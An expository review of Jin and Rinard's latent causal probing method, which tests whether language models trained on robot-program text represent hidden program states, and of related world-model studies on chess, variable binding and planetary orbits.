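Small probes alone could miss information, so Jin and Rinard kept everything about the probe the same and asked how its score would change if the language model had trained on text from a world where the instructions did something else. Any difference in the score would have to come through the language model.

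### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a directed graph whose arrows show which variables cause which. Jin and Rinard's introductory example is about whether an employee brings an umbrella to work. The weather affects the forecast, and the weather, the forecast and a late start all affect whether the employee brings the umbrella. Missing arrows also represent assumptions. There is no arrow from the weather to the late start, so the model assumes that rain doesn't make anyone late.

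The forecast is a mediator, because part of the weather's effect on the umbrella passes through it. To measure that part, imagine forcing the weather station to forecast sun whatever the weather, which is written do(forecast = sun). The "necessary indirect effect" of the forecast on a rainy day is then

E[umbrella | rain] − E[umbrella | rain, do(forecast = sun)]

where E is the average. If 80% of employees bring umbrellas on rainy days, but only 30% would do so after a false forecast of sun, the effect is 50 percentage points.

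The late start is a moderator. It changes how strongly the forecast matters, because someone rushing out of the door may not check the forecast. The weather doesn't act through the late start.

### From the robot's world to the probe's score

In the graph for the robot programs, the starting grid and the instructions are the initial causes. Each instruction acts on the current state to produce the next one. The training text contains only the first and last states, so the states in between are latent variables. Learning them can still help a model predict the next token. For example, if the robot is one square short of its final position and facing it, the last instruction is probably "move".

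Jin and Rinard then extended the graph to include the training of the language model and the probe. The rules of the robot's world, which they call M, can affect the probe's final score by three routes:

- They shape the text that trains the language model.
- They supply the correct answers that train the probe.
- They supply the correct answers used to grade the probe.

Only the first route passes through what the language model learned. Like the late start, the probe's size and training settings are moderators, so a researcher can use a large probe as long as it is the same on both sides of the comparison.

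Write acc(A, B) for the expected score when the language model trains on text from world A and the probe is trained and tested on world B. For an alternative world M′, the effect that passes through the language model is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

The second term requires training another language model from scratch, which is slow for a small model and far too expensive for a large one.

### Avoiding a second language model

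Keeping the same language model and training a second probe takes much less compute, and gives acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′). Jin and Rinard had made this kind of comparison in their first study. But if the states of M′ are harder to predict, the second probe will do worse regardless of what the language model has learned.

They therefore called M′ a valid baseline only if it meets two conditions:

1. acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)
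2. acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

The first says that when the language model and the probe share a world, M′ is at least as easy as M. The second says that when their worlds differ, probing for M′ is at least as easy as probing for M. Proposition 3.2 states that if M′ is a valid baseline and

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) > 0

then the effect through the language model is positive, whichever of the two worlds is treated as the original.

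The proof is short. By the second condition, acc(M′, M) is no higher than acc(M, M′), so subtracting it from acc(M, M) leaves at least as large a difference. That covers the case where M is the original. If M′ is the original, the effect is acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′), which the first condition makes at least as large as the cheap difference. (One equation in the published proof contains a slip, but the result follows from the two conditions.)

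So the difference between the two probes' scores is a lower bound on the language model's contribution. If the first probe scores 51% and the second scores 36% on a valid baseline, the first probe could have scored at most 36% with a language model trained in the alternative world. At least 15 points therefore came through the language model.

Checking the conditions directly would require training the second language model, so researchers have to argue that the conditions hold. For random robot programs, there is a good argument from symmetry. If M′ exchanges the meanings of "move" and "turnLeft", its text is the original text with those two words exchanged. Exchanging them makes no difference to an untrained network, so both conditions hold with equality.

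The argument is weaker for a three-way rotation, in which each of three instructions takes the next one's meaning. The first condition still holds, but the second compares rotating the meanings in one direction with rotating them in the other, and these need not be equally easy. Jin and Rinard used such a rotation for their main results and treated it as symmetric. Any asymmetry probably matters little in practice, because swapping the meanings of only "move" and "turnLeft" gave nearly the same result.

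### Bound and free variables

The training text may not determine the robot's state after every step. Suppose it contained a single program beginning "putMarker, turnRight". In the ordinary world, the robot puts down a marker and then turns right. In another, putMarker might send the robot to a random square, and turnRight might bring it back, put down a marker and turn it right. The two worlds differ in the state after the first instruction but match from the second onward, so the text is consistent with both.

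Jin and Rinard call a latent variable free in a given example if two causal models that both fit the training data give it different values there. It is bound if every model that fits the data gives it the same value. For programs of at least six instructions, the natural dividing line is the sixth step, because training never shows the result of running fewer. (The paper gives the training lengths as 6 to 10 in one place and 5 to 9 in another, so the line could be one step earlier.)

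A researcher can train a probe on either kind of state and test it on either kind, which gives four measurements:

| Probe trained on | Tested on bound states | Tested on free states |
|---|---|---|
| Bound states | deductive knowledge | inductive bias |
| Free states | deductive bias | inductive knowledge |

Inductive bias is the most interesting of these. A good score on it means that a probe of the hidden states, trained on cases where the text determines the answer, also works on cases where it doesn't.

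### What the experiment found

The two-layer probe scored about 51% on deductive knowledge and 58% on inductive knowledge. After subtracting the baseline, about 15 points of deductive knowledge and 7 points of inductive knowledge were attributable to the language model. Without this subtraction, the hidden states would have appeared to hold more about the free states than the bound ones.

The likely reason is that free states come early in a program. A probe can predict the robot's position after two instructions more easily than after eight, even if the hidden states contain only the instructions. The second probe has the same advantage, which the subtraction removes. Someone comparing only the raw scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the language model had learned.

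Jin and Rinard also concluded that the hidden states' inductive bias extends to instruction sequences whose results never appeared in the training text. This makes it harder to explain their findings as memorization of final grids.

Exchanging only left and right, however, gave an effect close to zero. Jin and Rinard replied that one valid baseline with a positive effect is enough. This is logically correct, since the proposition applies only when the difference is positive. They also claim only that some of the effect passes through the language model.

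But the zero is more informative than this reply suggests. When two instructions are simply swapped, both conditions hold with equality, so the easily computed difference equals the full effect. The probe would therefore have done about equally well on a language model trained in a mirrored world. Perhaps the model tracks the robot's path and the probe easily learns to mirror it. Or perhaps the hidden states distinguish moving from turning but carry little information about the direction of each turn. The model must use the difference between left and right somewhere, since most of its programs work, but this experiment doesn't show that it represents the difference in the robot's intermediate states.

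### The correction to the first study

In an appendix, Jin and Rinard wrote that the controls in their first study do not meet the conditions for a valid baseline. For example, under the full reassignment of meanings, most instructions turn the robot, so the text is not the original with some words exchanged, and the symmetry argument doesn't apply.

This objection doesn't apply to the control that exchanges left and right, but that control showed only a small gap in the first study and almost none in the second. The best evidence that the language model contributed to the results is therefore the differences of 15 and 7 points from the new baseline.

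### The thesis and its main claim

Jin's thesis combines the two studies and presents semantic probing interventions and latent causal probing as its two new techniques. According to Jin, the main innovation of latent causal probing is that it puts the origin of the training text and the steps of the probing experiment into one causal model. The abstract doesn't mention that this technique had cast doubt on the controls used with semantic probing interventions.

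Jin concludes in the thesis that language models are "latent concept learners", meaning that they can work out hidden variables that helped produce their training text, even though they are trained only to predict tokens. This claim is about what such models can do, and it doesn't require them to recover every hidden variable, to do so accurately, or to use what they recover when generating text.

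The evidence comes from one small language. The method will be hard to apply to English because it requires a second world in which the same words have different meanings, and that world has to be a valid baseline. Jin and Rinard acknowledged this difficulty, asking what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

### Does the model use what it represents?

In latent causal probing, "causal" refers to the path from the world, through the training text, to the probe's score, not to a path from the hidden states to what the model writes next.

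Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out criteria that clarify this distinction. They call a world model learned if no equally simple function could read it from the input, and emergent if no simple function could read it from the output. They call it causal only if it helps determine some aspect of the output. Jin's results bear mostly on the first criterion. The second plausibly holds too, because a single predicted instruction reveals little about where the robot is. He didn't test the third.

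A model can fail the third. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess games and used probes to read the board from their hidden states. They played legal moves chosen to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. If the models relied on that board, they should have made illegal moves in response. A model trained on ten million random games did so in 54% of attempts, compared with 67% when the legal moves were chosen at random. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the board read by the probe had no causal role in most of their models. However, their probes read only the last layer, so an earlier layer might have used the board.

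Editing the hidden states is a more direct test, but it has its own problems. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared several editing methods. They use "causal probing" to mean such edits, which differ from Jin's method. A good edit changes the chosen property completely and leaves other properties alone, but every method they tried traded one goal against the other. If an edit to the robot's position failed to change the next instruction, the reason might therefore be only that the edit was incomplete.

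There is good evidence of use in a similar setting. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small model from scratch on 17-line programs with lines such as "b = 8" and "q = b". The model had to give the value of one variable, which could require following a chain of four assignments. They also ran each program with a different number at the start of the chain, and copied parts of the hidden states from that run into the original one. At certain points along the chain, this made the model answer with the new number. But their training task required the model to output a variable's value, whereas Jin's never required it to output the robot's position. The study shows that such models can learn to carry values through a program and use them, but it doesn't show whether Jin's model did.

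### Is it a coherent model of the world?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cited Jin and Rinard's first study as an example of research with probes and raised a different objection. Several descriptions of the world may be readable from the same hidden states, and an ordinary probe can't show which one the model relies on. Instead of probing, Vafa and colleagues gave a trained model a small new task that depended only on the true state, and looked at how the model generalized.

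One of their tests is close to the robot experiment. An agent moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five squares. After the model was trained on sequences of moves, its top prediction was always a legal move. Vafa and colleagues then labelled each square 0 or 1 at random, trained the model further on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences that ended on the same square. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48, while one that had not had the first round of training scored 0.27. The first round had helped, but the model was still far from basing its labels on the squares.

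Their models for the board game Othello often treated two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Jin's model could not use this shortcut because every robot instruction is always allowed, but it might still have kept only the parts of the robot's state that help it reach the final grid. Jin's baseline can show that the hidden states carry information about one world rather than another, but not that they form a complete map.

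Results like these can depend heavily on the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had also trained a model to predict the orbits of planets, which made excellent predictions without learning Newton's law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a similar model to represent Newtonian forces by giving it continuous coordinates, adding noise during training and letting it see only the most recent positions. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the original failure that such models can never learn the underlying law, or from Jin's success with a very simple language that they usually do.

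### Larger models and follow-up experiments

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested the idea of changed meanings on eleven leading models. They put the rules of a small version of the programming language C in the prompt and asked for the result of running a program. Accuracy reached 90% under the usual rules, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when they changed the rules (for example, by making "+" subtract) or made the programs more complicated. This challenges Jin less than the title suggests, because he asked whether models learn meanings from their training text, and a model that keeps adding when told to subtract has learned something about "+". The losses on complicated programs are more of a problem for him, because they suggest that the models' grasp of the rules breaks down over many steps.

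The most relevant recent evidence on ordinary English comes from a study led by Michael Lepori and co-written by Ellie Pavlick, who had praised Jin's design. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, the team compared models' hidden states for sentences about cooling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". Patterns in those states distinguished even improbable events from impossible ones with about 85% accuracy, and began to appear in models with more than two billion parameters. Where people disagreed about a sentence, the models' estimates were often similarly divided.

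This fits Jin's claim, since whether an event could happen is a fact about the world that people rarely write down. But for English there is no exact record of the hidden variables and no obvious valid baseline. The patterns might partly reflect which words tend to appear together.

Few researchers have built directly on the robot experiment. *Future Token Prediction* (2024) reused the task with a million training programs to compare two ways of training a model, but measured only how many correct programs each model wrote. Webb and Ramapuram (2026), in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, independently trained a small model only on programs and used a linear probe to look for the numbers those programs compute. The probe did about as well as guessing the most common answer, so the result gives little evidence about what the model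 had learned. No known study by another group has repeated Jin's probing of the robot's intermediate states or tested his baselines on a new model.
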